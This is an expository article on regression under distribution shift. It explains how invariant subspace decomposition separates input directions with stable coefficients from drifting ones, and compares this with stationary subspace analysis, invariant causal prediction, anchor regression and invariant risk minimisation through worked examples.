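# Separating stable from drifting input directions for prediction under distribution shift

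## Prediction when the relation between inputs and target changes

Regression is the task of predicting a numerical target, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, from inputs such as the temperature and the day of the week. An analyst fits a rule to past cases where both the inputs and the target are known, then applies it to new cases where only the inputs are known. The usual justification assumes that the past and new cases come from the same distribution. Distribution shift means that they do not. For example, when a sensor ages or a market enters a recession, a rule that fitted the old data well can fit the new data badly.

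When there are several inputs, some combinations of them (directions in the input space) may keep the same relation to the target over the whole record, while the relation along other directions drifts. An analyst who can tell the two apart can estimate the stable part from all past data and relearn only the drifting part from recent data. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2024) develops this idea for linear models.

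### The linear model and two kinds of shift

At each time t there is a vector X_t of p inputs and a target Y_t, and the model is

Y_t = X_t·γ_t + ε_t

The product X_t·γ_t multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The weights γ_t form the coefficient vector. The subscript t means that they can change over time, whereas ordinary linear regression uses one fixed set of weights. The noise ε_t has mean zero whatever the values of the inputs. Lazzaretto and colleagues also assume that observations at different times are independent. In her doctoral thesis, *Exploiting invariance to learn under distribution shifts*, Lazzaretto (2026) acknowledges that this is a strong simplification for many time series. Adding past values to the inputs is a simple but partial remedy.

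In this model, the distribution of the inputs can change while γ_t stays fixed, which is called covariate shift, or γ_t itself can change, which is called concept shift or concept drift. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement, recalibration and seasonal swings as typical causes of covariate shift in time series, and attributes concept shift to outside interventions and changes of regime. Textbook definitions of each kind hold the other fixed, but Lazzaretto and colleagues allow both at the same time. *Drift Happens* (2026), which studies how well different neural networks withstand shifts over time, also lists label shift, a change in the distribution of the target. The linear model does not need to treat label shift separately, because the distribution of Y_t follows from the inputs, the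 coefficients and the noise.

Coefficients often drift because a relevant variable is missing from the data. Suppose that the target is X + Z, where Z is unrecorded and equals a_t·X plus noise. The best coefficient on X is then 1 + a_t, which changes whenever the association between X and Z changes, even though the mechanism behind the target stays the same. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) gives missing variables and hidden confounders as the reason changes in the relation between inputs and target are so common in tabular data. In image recognition, where human labels are consistent, shifts in the inputs are more common than changes in that relation.

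### Least squares, explained variance and projection

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they are uncorrelated, meaning they have no linear association. The covariance matrix Σ_t is the p-by-p table of covariances between the p inputs at time t, with their variances on the diagonal.

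Least squares chooses the weights β that minimize the mean squared prediction error. For variables with mean zero, the solution at time t is Σ_t⁻¹ Cov(X_t, Y_t), which equals γ_t under the model above, whatever Σ_t is. A shift in the inputs alone therefore doesn't change the best coefficients, although it changes how much an error in each coefficient adds to the prediction error. If the relation isn't linear, however, the best linear fit depends on where the inputs lie, so a covariate shift changes the best coefficients too.

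A convenient measure of how well some weights β do at time t is the explained variance, the variance of the target minus the variance of the prediction error:

Var(Y_t) − Var(Y_t − X_t·β) = 2 Cov(Y_t, X_t·β) − Var(X_t·β)

It reaches its maximum at β = γ_t, and a constant prediction scores zero. A negative value means that predicting the same number every time would have been better. Dividing by the variance of the target gives R², which fell far below zero in an experiment by Lazzaretto and colleagues. They used a laboratory tunnel in which a sensor measures the light from two LEDs and from a stronger source that shines through two polarising filters. The angle between the filters determines how strongly the source affects the sensor. A least-squares regression that omitted this angle, fitted once to the first 7,000 observations, had an R² of 0.558 on those observations. On the next 1,000,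 with the filters at a much smaller angle, its R² was −10.703, which means that the variance of its errors was nearly twelve times the variance of the sensor reading.

The last tool is orthogonal projection. A subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the nearest point in that subspace, and the difference between the vector and its projection is perpendicular to the subspace. For a line along a direction u of length 1, the projection of v is (u·v)u. If two subspaces are perpendicular and their dimensions add up to that of the whole space, every vector is the sum of its projections onto the two.

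### A stable direction with two inputs

Lazzaretto and colleagues illustrate their method with two inputs and the coefficient vector

γ_t = (1.5√3 + 1 − √3·t/n, t/n − 1.5 + √3)

where t runs from 1 to n over the historical record. Both coefficients change. Anyone looking at the inputs one at a time would conclude that nothing here is stable, and selecting a subset of the inputs would not help, because neither has a constant weight.

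Rotating the axes clockwise by 30 degrees gives the new coordinates, roughly 0.87·X₁ − 0.5·X₂ and 0.5·X₁ + 0.87·X₂. In these coordinates, the first weight falls from 3 to 1 and the second stays at 2.

| Time | Weights on the original inputs | Weight on the first rotated axis | Weight on the second rotated axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the record | (3.60, 0.23) | 3 | 2 |
| Middle of the record | (2.73, 0.73) | 2 | 2 |
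| End of the record | (1.87, 1.23) | 1 | 2 |
| End of the later test period | (−0.28, 2.47) | −1.48 | 2 |

The second rotated axis is a stable direction because the projection of γ_t onto it is (1, 1.73) at every time. γ_t changes only along the first axis. In the last row, the drifting weight has changed sign. It ranges from about −1.5 to 1 during the test period, compared with 1 to 3 in the historical record, so an analyst could not have observed the test-period values in past data, however much was available.

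The two mixtures in the example are uncorrelated at every time, even though their variances change randomly from one time to the next. This matters as much as the constant weight. If the mixtures were correlated, a regression on the stable mixture alone would pick up part of the drifting mixture's effect, and its coefficient would change over time. When the angle is unknown, Lazzaretto and colleagues find the axes from the covariance matrices.

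### What the usual remedies give up

Pooled regression fits the whole record by least squares and ignores time. It uses the most data, and Lazzaretto notes that a pooled predictor often does better on average than a cautious one and may be preferable when shifts are mild. Under drift, though, it estimates an average of the coefficients over time, which may not be correct at any particular time. In the running example, it settles near 2 for both rotated weights. Suppose both rotated axes have variance v. The explained variance of the pooled fit is then 4v times the current weight on the drifting direction, which is 12v at the start of the record, 4v at its end, and about −5.9v at the end of the test period. The stable direction alone would still have explained 4v at the end of the test period.

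Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, give a similar example with two independent inputs of variance 1 and coefficients (1, η), where η ranges evenly from −4 to 6. The pooled coefficients are (1, 1), and their explained variance is 2η. This averages 2 over all values of η, twice what the first input would achieve alone. But the pooled fit is harmful in the 40 per cent of cases where η is negative, and its explained variance falls to −8 at η = −4. They also tried to forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from the last five minutes of returns on twelve financial instruments. The least-squares fit worked very well only in the early part of the training period and did much worse on the later test data. A shortage of data is very unlikely to be the reason, since they had more than half a million training observations for only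 60 coefficients.

The obvious way to handle a changing relation is to drop old data, as a rolling-window regression does by using only the most recent observations. The difficulty is choosing the length of the window. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, analyze this trade-off for binary classification. With r recent observations, the error from having too few data is of order √(ν/r), where ν measures how rich the family of candidate rules is (its VC dimension). The error from data being out of date is at most of order rΔ, where Δ bounds how far the distribution moves in one step. The two balance at a window of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which leaves an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), so even with the best window the error bound grows with both the complexity of the family and the speed of drift. Earlier methods required Δ to be known in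 advance. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid this by doubling the window for as long as the estimates from the last r and the last 2r observations agree to within sampling error, and their method also covers linear regression.

The best window length for predicting stock returns can change greatly over time. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 and measures R² against a forecast of zero. In the 1990 recession, the shortest window had an R² of 0.009, while the medium and long windows had negative values. In the 2001 recession, the best long window had an R² of 0.117. Choosing both the model and the window at each date raised the average R² over the whole period to 0.049, a modest but useful gain of 14 per cent over the best fixed window.

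Forgetting schemes give older observations less weight instead of discarding them as a window does. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, express all of these methods as minimising a weighted sum of the losses in past periods. Equal weights give pooling, weights that shrink by a constant factor per period give exponential forgetting, and putting all the weight on the last period gives the shortest possible window. In their model, which treats shifts as the sum of many small random changes, pooling is optimal when sampling noise dominates. When the shifts dominate, the best weights favour the latest period or decay exponentially, depending on how the random changes persist over time.

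Each of these weights applies to a whole observation, so none of them can treat directions differently. An analyst who discards a ten-year-old observation because it is misleading about the drifting direction also loses its information about the stable one. In the running example, Lazzaretto and colleagues use rolling windows of 16 observations, and an ordinary regression on such a window has to estimate both regression weights from those 16, including the one that never moved. The waste grows with the number of inputs. They cite a bound proved by Mourtada in 2022, which shows that no method using only m recent observations can guarantee an expected squared error (beyond the noise itself) below σ²p/m, where σ² is the noise variance and p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and thirty observations, this bound is a third of the noise variance.

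Varying-coefficient models estimate γ_t as a smooth curve over time, and state-space filters update it step by step. Both can follow gradual change closely, but their forecasts also rely on the most recent observations and can be very inaccurate when the coefficients jump. Meinshausen and Bühlmann add that fitting such models is computationally very demanding and often yields more information than the forecaster wanted.

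### Why some restriction on the change is unavoidable

No method can cope with every possible change in the relation between inputs and target. For a linear predictor, suppose the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs stays fixed and the future coefficient vector may be any one of several vectors b. The explained variance of fixed weights β is then 2β·Σb − β·Σβ. If some weighted average of the possible vectors b is zero (the simplest case is a vector and its negative), the same weighted average of the explained variances is −β·Σβ, which is negative unless β is zero. Any nonzero β therefore does worse than predicting a constant for at least one possible b, so the only safe choice is to predict a constant. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove more generally that the weights with the highest worst-case explained variance are the point nearest the origin, in a distance that depends on Σ, among all weighted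 averages of the possible coefficient vectors.

The same result shows that a stable direction can preserve a useful guarantee even when another direction drifts. In the running example, the drifting weight can take any value, positive or negative, but every possible coefficient vector has a 2 on the second rotated axis, so no average of them can be zero.

Prediction requires an assumption about how the relation between inputs and target changes, even with recent labelled data. If the coefficients could jump arbitrarily between the last observation and the next, even a perfect estimate of their last value would not help predict the next target. Something about the relation must carry over, and the evidence for what does has to come from how the relation varied in the past.

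An environment is a setting within which the data follow one distribution, such as a hospital or one condition of an experiment. Researchers who compare environments usually know which observation belongs to which environment. Periods of time can also serve as environments, but Lazzaretto points out some differences. Neighbouring times tend to resemble one another, which provides extra information. However, the dates of the changes may be unknown, and a short period leaves few observations, with no way to collect more once it has passed.

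### Two prediction tasks

Lazzaretto and colleagues distinguish two tasks by the data available. Both start from historical data, which consist of n observations of the inputs and target, and the goal in both is to predict the target at a later time t*, when only the inputs are known.

In zero-shot prediction, the forecaster has no labelled observations from the new period, and therefore no information about the current values of the drifting coefficients. In the adaptation task, the forecaster has the historical data and a second, much smaller set, the adaptation data, which consists of m consecutive labelled observations between the end of the historical record and t*. The formal set-up requires m to be larger than p, so that an ordinary regression on the adaptation window is possible. It also assumes that the coefficients, the covariance matrix and the noise variance are constant, or nearly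 so, from the start of the window up to t*. The drifting coefficients may vary over the historical data.

In the running example, n is 1,000 and m is 16. The forecaster predicts one target, learns its true value, moves the window forward one step and predicts again, 350 times in all. The natural baseline is the pooled regression on the same 1,000 observations for the zero-shot task, and the rolling-window regression on the same 16 observations for the adaptation task.

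## Choosing which property must stay constant

Zero-shot prediction and adaptation both work only if some property of the historical data still holds at time t*. Statisticians have proposed several such properties, and a direction that is stable under one definition can be unstable under another. The choice of property determines which changes a predictor can handle and how much useful information it discards.

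### Inputs whose own distribution is constant

Stationary subspace analysis, which von Bünau and colleagues introduced in 2009, splits a set of time series into combinations whose distribution stays the same and combinations whose distribution changes. In the notation used here, the model that *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* (2011) sets out is

X_t = A_s·s_t + A_n·n_t

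where s_t contains the stationary sources, n_t contains the non-stationary ones, and the mixing matrices A_s and A_n do not change over time. The aim is to find a matrix P for which P·A_n = 0, because P·X_t then contains nothing from the non-stationary sources. "Stationary" has a weak meaning here. According to *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes* (2019), the original work required only a constant mean and a constant covariance matrix, and it assumed that observations at different times are independent.

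The original algorithm, as *Stationary subspace analysis based on second-order statistics* (2021) describes it, cuts the record into K segments and compares their means and covariances. It treats each segment as a normal distribution and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the analyst first shifts and rescales the inputs so that the segment means μ_k average zero and the segment covariances Σ_k average the identity matrix. If P has perpendicular rows of length 1, the objective is then, up to constants,

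L(P) = Σ_k [ |P·μ_k|² − log det(P·Σ_k·Pᵀ) ]

The first term grows when the projected mean changes between segments. The second grows when the projected covariance changes, because the average covariance is fixed and the sum of the log-determinants is largest when all segments have the same projected covariance. The problem is not convex, so the algorithm improves P in gradient steps.

*Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis* (2011) notes that adding a stationary component to a non-stationary source leaves it non-stationary, but adding a non-stationary component to a stationary source does not generally leave it stationary. The data therefore don't determine the true non-stationary sources. This matters little for change-point detection, where any strongly non-stationary combination works.

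A more basic problem for regression is that the objective of stationary subspace analysis does not include the target. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, give an example with one input X and 200 observations. The input and the noise are both standard normal throughout, but the coefficient is 1 for the first hundred observations and −1 for the rest. Stationary subspace analysis would keep X, although no fixed nonzero coefficient improves prediction in both halves.

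Conversely, suppose Y = 2X + ε at all times and the variance of X rises from 1 to 9. The method would discard X because its variance changes, even though the prediction 2X explains 4 units of Y's variance before the rise and 36 after it.

In the running example, the variances of the two rotated mixtures are independent random draws between 0 and 1 at each time. Over a long segment, both variances average about one half, so every segment has nearly the same covariance matrix and all directions look stationary. From one time point to the next, both variances change. At either scale, the method fails to separate the weight that drifts from the weight that stays at 2.

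### A target whose distribution is constant given some inputs

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, puts the requirement on the relation to the target instead. It uses data from several labelled environments. A subset S of the inputs is invariant if there are an intercept μ, coefficients γ that are zero outside S, and a noise distribution F such that in every environment e

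Y^e = μ + X^e·γ + ε^e, with ε^e independent of the inputs in S and ε^e ~ F

The inputs may have any distribution in each environment, but the coefficients and the noise distribution, including its variance, must be the same in all of them. Equivalently, the distribution of Y given the inputs in S must not depend on the environment.

The motivation is causal. If S contains all the direct causes of Y, and nobody intervenes on Y, then S is invariant whatever happens to the other variables. A set that includes inputs affected by Y may not be invariant. Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + η, where ε has variance 1 and η has variance s. The best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 1 − k and k, where k = 1/(1 + s). When s rises from 1 to 4, the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), because X₂ has become a noisier copy of Y. A regression on X₁ alone has coefficient 1 in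 both environments.

Several subsets can be invariant at once, so the method tests every subset and returns only the inputs common to all the subsets it does not reject. In one version of the test, the analyst fits a regression on all environments but one, predicts the target in the one left out, and rejects the subset if the errors are too large given the estimated noise. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, the method returns a false cause with probability at most α, because the intersection lies inside the true set of causes whenever the test does not reject that set. The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since ten inputs already have 1,024 subsets.

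Peters and colleagues illustrate the procedure with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varies more in the intervention data than in the observational data, so the empty set of predictors is not invariant. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant. The method would then return YPL273W, unless a subset without that gene also passes the test, in which case it would return nothing.

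An empty result is ambiguous, because the method returns one both when nothing has changed and when the mechanism behind the target has changed. With a single environment, the target's distribution is trivially constant, so the empty set passes the test and the intersection of the accepted sets is empty. If someone intervenes on the target, the tests should reject every subset, and Pfister and colleagues define the output as empty in that case too. Adding environments cannot shrink the set of causes that the method can identify in principle. Hidden variables weaken the guarantee, but under further assumptions the inputs the method returns are still direct or indirect causes of the target.

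This caution is better suited to finding causes than to prediction. Lazzaretto notes that the selected inputs often have limited predictive power, and describes an alternative by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018), who choose the largest invariant subset instead of the intersection. If s is fixed at 1 in the example with X₁ and X₂, and only the variance of X₁ changes, both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} are invariant. Predicting from their intersection, {X₁}, leaves an error variance of 1, while the largest subset, {X₁, X₂}, gives the prediction 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ and halves the error variance.

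The extra input is safe to use only while its relation to the target stays the same. If X₂ later becomes −Y + η, the error variance of the larger model exceeds the variance of Y by 1.5, so predicting a constant would be more accurate. A model using X₁ alone would still have an error variance of 1. The training environments contained no sign of this change, because the relation between Y and X₂ was the same in all of them.

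#### When nobody has labelled the environments

When the dates of the changes are unknown, an analyst can form environments by splitting the data on any variable that the target does not influence, for example one that precedes it in time, but a badly placed split hides the changes. Pfister and colleagues therefore replace "in every environment" by "at every time". A subset S is invariant if

Y_t = μ + X_t^S·β + ε_t for all t

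where X_t^S holds the inputs in S and the noise terms are independent draws from one normal distribution, independent of the inputs in S. The inputs can change at every step and can depend on their own past.

Pfister and colleagues argue against locating the change points first and then applying the original method to the segments. Searching for changes in the inputs can invalidate the error guarantee, and searching only the target can miss changes in the inputs. They instead regress Y on the inputs in S over the whole record and divide the residual vector by its Euclidean norm. If S is invariant, these scaled residuals depend only on the inputs and on standard normal noise, so the analyst can simulate their distribution. The test then compares coefficients and residual variances between blocks of time, over a grid of possible change points.

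Their example with the changing sign shows why the test must compare coefficients. The pooled coefficient is about zero, and the residuals have mean 0 and variance 2 in both halves, so a plot of the residuals against time shows no change. A regression of the residuals on X gives a slope of 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. Peters and colleagues also offer a faster test that compares only the means and variances of the pooled residuals, which would miss this change. When the test compares coefficients, {X} fails and the empty set passes, since Y has the same normal distribution throughout. Predicting a constant is correct here. If the coefficient is instead always 2 and only the variance of X rises, {X} passes and the empty set fails, which is also correct.

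In the running example, all four subsets of the inputs fail. The full set fails because the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ change, and the empty set fails because the variance of Y changes. The single-input subsets fail too. At times when the two mixtures have equal variances, X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, and the coefficient from regressing Y on X₁ alone falls from 3.60 to 1.87 over the record, while the coefficient on X₂ alone rises from 0.23 to 1.23.

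Rotating the inputs first would not fix this by itself. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the rotated mixtures and w_t is the drifting weight on Z₁, then Y_t = w_t·Z₁ + 2·Z₂ + ε_t. A regression on Z₂ has the constant coefficient 2, but its error is w_t·Z₁ + ε_t, whose variance shrinks as w_t falls from 3 to 1. The distribution of Y given Z₂ therefore changes, and the test would reject {Z₂} as well. To count Z₂ as stable, an analyst has to both allow mixtures of the inputs and stop requiring a constant error distribution.

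### Residuals that are uncorrelated with a known source of shift

Sometimes the analyst has measured the cause of the shift. Anchor regression, which Lazzaretto attributes to Rothenhäusler and colleagues (2021), uses an exogenous variable E, meaning one that neither the inputs nor the target influence. With all variables centred at zero, the stability condition is

E[(Y − X·β)·E] = 0

where the outer E denotes an average. The prediction error must be uncorrelated with the anchor. The method does not impose this exactly. Its loss combines prediction error with a penalty for violating the condition, and the resulting predictor is robust to shifts in the directions along which the anchor moves the data, up to a size that depends on the weight of the penalty.

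Anchors help most when a hidden variable affects both the input and the target. Let X = E + H and Y = X + H, where E is the anchor and H is a hidden variable with variance 1, independent of E. For a coefficient b, the error is (1 − b)·E + (2 − b)·H, which is uncorrelated with E only if b = 1. The error is then H, whatever value the anchor takes. Least squares gives a coefficient of 1.5 when the anchor has variance 1 and 1.1 when it has variance 9. Invariant causal prediction would reject both {X} and the empty set across these two settings, but requiring the error to be uncorrelated with the measured anchor still gives b = 1.

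The condition does not protect against a drifting coefficient, though. In a modified version of the example from Pfister and colleagues, the coefficient is 3 in the first half and −1 in the second, and the anchor labels the halves +1 and −1. The input has mean zero in both halves, so the error does too for any b, and every b satisfies the condition. Least squares on the whole record gives b = 1. In the second half, the explained variance for this b is 2·(−1) − 1 = −3, which is worse than predicting a constant.

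Lazzaretto mentions two stronger versions. One requires the error to be fully independent of the exogenous variable, and the other requires the error to have the same distribution in every environment. Neither helps in this example. The error variance is (3 − b)² + 1 in the first half and (1 + b)² + 1 in the second, and the two are equal only at b = 1. The error then has the same normal distribution in both halves, so both versions accept b = 1, even though it does worse than a constant in the second half, and reject every other coefficient, including zero. If the environments are time periods, both would also reject the stable direction of the running example, because the variance of its error changes with w_t.

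### One rule that is best in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, drops the requirement on the error distribution. It looks for a representation φ, a function that turns the inputs into features, together with a single rule b that turns the features into a prediction. In Lazzaretto's summary, φ is acceptable if there is one b such that, in every environment e,

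b minimises the expected loss R^e(b ∘ φ)

where b ∘ φ means applying φ first and b second. In other words, an analyst who refitted the final rule separately in each environment would gain nothing.

With squared error and no restriction on b, the best rule is the mean of Y given the features, so the definition requires only that this conditional mean be the same in every environment. The spread of the errors around it may change. In the running example, the stable direction φ(X) = Z₂ satisfies this requirement because Z₁ and Z₂ are uncorrelated, which makes the best coefficient 2 at all times. In the example with the changing sign, φ(X) = X does not, because the best rule is X in one half and −X in the other.

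Useless representations can also satisfy the definition. If the mean of Y is the same in every environment, a φ that maps every input to zero satisfies it, so the analyst still has to choose the most predictive φ among those that do. Lazzaretto points out that these methods impose invariance indirectly, through a training objective, and do not explicitly search for the most predictive invariant function. The resulting guarantees are weaker than those of the causal methods and depend on the training procedure and on having enough environments. However, φ can be nonlinear, and the definition does not assume a particular model of the shift.

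Some later variants add conditions that can cause problems. One penalises differences in loss between environments, which would count against a stable rule such as predicting 2·Z₂. The error variance of that prediction is w_t²·Var(Z₁) plus the noise variance, so its loss falls as w_t goes from 3 to 1, even though 2 remains the best coefficient.

### A prediction that is uncorrelated with its own error

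Lazzaretto and colleagues define stability for a single vector of weights. They call β time-invariant over the historical record if, at every time t in it,

Cov(Y_t − X_t·β, X_t·β) = 0

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the prediction. Any least-squares fit has this property on the data it was fitted to, but the definition requires one fixed β to have it at every time.

The reason for choosing this condition comes from a short calculation. Write the target as the sum of the error and the prediction, Y = (Y − X·β) + X·β. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so

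Var(Y) = Var(Y − X·β) + Var(X·β) + 2·Cov(Y − X·β, X·β)

Moving the error variance to the left gives

explained variance = Var(Y) − Var(Y − X·β) = 2·Cov(Y − X·β, X·β) + Var(X·β)

If the covariance is zero, the explained variance equals Var(X·β), which cannot be negative. A time-invariant β therefore never does worse than a constant when the condition holds. Its explained variance still changes with the distribution of the inputs, but no longer with the coefficients. Variances do not depend on means, so the comparison assumes the best constant and the best intercept for each time. If the mean of Y drifts, the intercept has to change with it.

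Regressing the target on the prediction gives another way to read the condition. The slope is r_t = Cov(Y_t, X_t·β)/Var(X_t·β), and the explained variance equals (2r_t − 1)·Var(X_t·β). Zero covariance between the residual and the prediction means r_t = 1, so no rescaling of the prediction would improve it. A predictor becomes harmful when r_t falls below one half, meaning its predictions are more than twice as large as they should be. For the pooled fit at the end of the running example's test period, r_t is about 0.13.

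This also explains the link to invariant risk minimisation. Suppose the only feature is the number X·β and the final rule can only rescale it. Then a time-invariant β is one whose best scale factor is always 1.

When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the condition becomes β·(γ_t − β) = 0, which means that the line from the origin to β is perpendicular to the line from β to γ_t. With two inputs, the vectors β that satisfy this form a circle whose diameter runs from the origin to γ_t. A time-invariant β must lie on the circle for every t. In the running example, all the γ_t lie on one straight line, and every circle passes through the point on that line nearest the origin, (1, 1.73). The circles share only that point and the origin. If the two mixtures have unequal variances, the circles become ellipses that still pass through both points.

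The same result follows from the weights. For a prediction b₁·Z₁ + b₂·Z₂, the covariance is

b₁·(w_t − b₁)·Var(Z₁) + b₂·(2 − b₂)·Var(Z₂)

Because w_t and the two variances change separately, the sum is zero at all times only if b₁ = 0 and b₂ is 0 or 2. The zero vector meets this condition, so Lazzaretto and colleagues look for the most predictive time-invariant vector, which here has b₂ = 2 and gives the prediction 2·Z₂.

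The definition also handles the other two test cases correctly. When the coefficient on X changes from 1 to −1, only b = 0 satisfies it. When the coefficient stays at 2 and the variance of X rises, b = 2 satisfies it. Unlike invariant causal prediction, the definition allows the noise variance to change.

Requiring zero covariance between a prediction and its error can still reject useful predictors. In the anchor example with the hidden variable H, the best coefficient on X moves from 1.5 to 1.1, so zero is the only time-invariant choice. Yet a coefficient of 1 would have explained 4 of a possible 4.5 units of variance in the first setting and 12 of a possible 12.1 in the second. Its predictions have positive covariance with their errors, so it explains more variance than the zero-covariance formula gives. The maximin estimator of Meinshausen and Bühlmann allows such predictors because it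 only needs the covariance to be non-negative at the observed times. The stricter condition ensures that the explained variance does not depend on how far the coefficients drift.

### When a stable direction has no causal meaning

Lazzaretto acknowledges that the invariant component β_inv is a stable predictive quantity with no straightforward causal interpretation, so it can't be used to predict the effect of an intervention. In the running example, the stable prediction is X₁ + 1.73·X₂. If the full coefficients γ_t were the causal effects, raising X₁ by one unit while holding X₂ fixed would raise the target by 3.60 at the start of the record and by 1.87 at the end, but the stable prediction would rise by 1 both times.

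Without a causal reading, there is also one less reason to expect the stability to last. The argument for causal inputs is that the mechanism producing Y stays the same when other parts of the system change, so a new and larger shift in the inputs should not matter. The prediction 2·Z₂ also depends on Z₁ and Z₂ remaining uncorrelated. If they acquire a covariance c, the prediction's explained variance becomes 4·Var(Z₂) + 4·w_t·c. At the end of the test period w_t is −1.48, so if Z₁ and Z₂ have equal variances, a correlation above 0.68 would make the prediction worse than a constant, even though the weight on Z₂ would still be exactly 2.

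Lazzaretto and colleagues found a mild form of this in the light tunnel. Physically, the stable subspace should have two dimensions, because the filters do not affect the light from either LED. The estimated subspace had only one dimension and put most of its weight on the first LED. This is probably because the second LED had a correlation of −0.107 with the main light source in the historical data, compared with 0.004 for the first. A reader who took the result as a description of the apparatus would wrongly conclude that the effect of the second LED drifts.

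Invariant causal prediction would probably have returned no predictors in this experiment. It assumes that the mechanism behind the sensor reading stays fixed, but when the filter angle is missing from the data, a change of angle alters that mechanism. The zero-covariance condition allows the target's mechanism to be only partly stable.

Neither approach covers every case the other does. In the earlier example with the cause X₁ and the effect X₂, where the noise variance s in X₂ changes, the subset {X₁} is invariant. The weights (1, 0) also satisfy the zero-covariance condition, since the error ε is unrelated to X₁. But no pair of perpendicular axes stays uncorrelated when s changes, so a search restricted to perpendicular subspaces would miss this predictor. The mixtures X₁ and X₂ − X₁, which are not perpendicular, are uncorrelated at every time. The weight on X₁ is always 1, while the weight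 on X₂ − X₁ is k, which drifts. Lazzaretto and colleagues show that a similar decomposition exists for non-perpendicular subspaces, but their main method uses perpendicular ones.

The table compares the definitions for linear predictors, except that invariant risk minimisation also allows nonlinear features.

| Definition | What must stay constant | Data needed | Shifts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
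| Stationary subspace analysis | Mean and covariance of the projected inputs | Inputs over time | Any change in the discarded input directions; no check on the relation to Y |
| Invariant causal prediction | Distribution of Y given every accepted subset; keeps the inputs common to all of them | Inputs and target in labelled environments | Any change in the inputs, but none in the mechanism or noise of Y |
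| Sequential version | The same, at every time | Inputs and target in time order | The same, at unknown dates |
| Largest stable subset | Distribution of Y given the largest accepted subset | Inputs and target in labelled environments | Changes that leave this distribution intact, as in the training environments |
| Anchor regression | Zero correlation between the error and the anchor | Inputs, target and a measured anchor | Shifts along the anchor's directions, up to a chosen size |
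| Invariant risk minimisation | The best rule on the learned features | Inputs and target in labelled environments | Changes in the inputs, noise and discarded features that leave the best rule intact |
| Zero covariance | Zero covariance between the prediction and its error | Inputs and target over time | Changes in input covariances, noise variance and coefficients that preserve the zero covariance |

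## Splitting the inputs into uncorrelated parts and sorting them

The zero-covariance condition lets an analyst check whether a given vector β is time-invariant, but it doesn't show how to find one. Lazzaretto and colleagues construct one by splitting the input space into uncorrelated parts and sorting these by whether their coefficients change. The construction is easiest to follow if Σ_t and γ_t are known exactly at every time in the historical record. In practice, both must be estimated from a finite sample, which adds difficulties.

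### Why the parts must be uncorrelated

Suppose an analyst already knows which directions have constant weights. Let Z_inv hold the coordinates of the inputs along those directions and Z_res the coordinates along the others, so that

Y_t = Z_inv·b + Z_res·d_t + ε_t

where b is constant and d_t drifts. If the analyst predicts from Z_inv alone, the best weights at time t are Var(Z_inv)⁻¹ Cov(Z_inv, Y_t). Substituting the model for Y_t gives

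best weights on Z_inv alone = b + Var(Z_inv)⁻¹ Cov(Z_inv, Z_res) d_t

Econometricians call the added term omitted-variable bias. It is proportional to d_t, so the best weights on the stable part drift too. They also change if the covariance between the parts changes while d_t stays fixed. The bias is zero for every possible d_t only if Z_inv and Z_res are uncorrelated.

In the running example, the stable mixture Z₂ has weight 2 and the drifting mixture Z₁ has a weight w_t that falls from 3 to 1. Suppose both mixtures had variance 1 and covariance 0.5. The best weight for predicting from Z₂ alone would then be 2 + 0.5·w_t, which is 3.5 at the start of the record, 2.5 at its end and 1.26 at the end of the test period.

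Putting both mixtures into one regression only partly solves the problem. At any single time, the regression recovers the weight 2 exactly, however strong the correlation. But we separate the stable part so that we can estimate it from the whole record, and a pooled regression gives Z₁ a single weight even though w_t changes. Suppose w_t is 3 and the covariance is 0.5 in the first half of the record, w_t is 1 and the covariance is zero in the second half, and all variances are 1. The pooled weights are 1.93 on Z₁ and 2.27 on Z₂. The weight on Z₂ is too high because the covariance was large when w_t was large. If the mixtures had been uncorrelated throughout, it would have been exactly 2.

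*Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2026) uses the same fact in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes a reward. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, leaving out the residual features does not bias the estimate of β_inv, and leaving out the invariant features does not bias the estimate of δ_t.

### Decorrelating partitions

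Take a set of perpendicular subspaces S₁, …, S_q that together span the whole input space, and let Π_i be the matrix that projects a vector onto S_i. Lazzaretto and colleagues call the set an orthogonal decorrelating partition if, at every time t in the historical record,

Cov(Π_i X_t, Π_j X_t) = 0 for all i ≠ j

At least one decorrelating partition always exists, because the whole space counts as a partition with a single part. A decorrelating partition is irreducible if no other has more parts.

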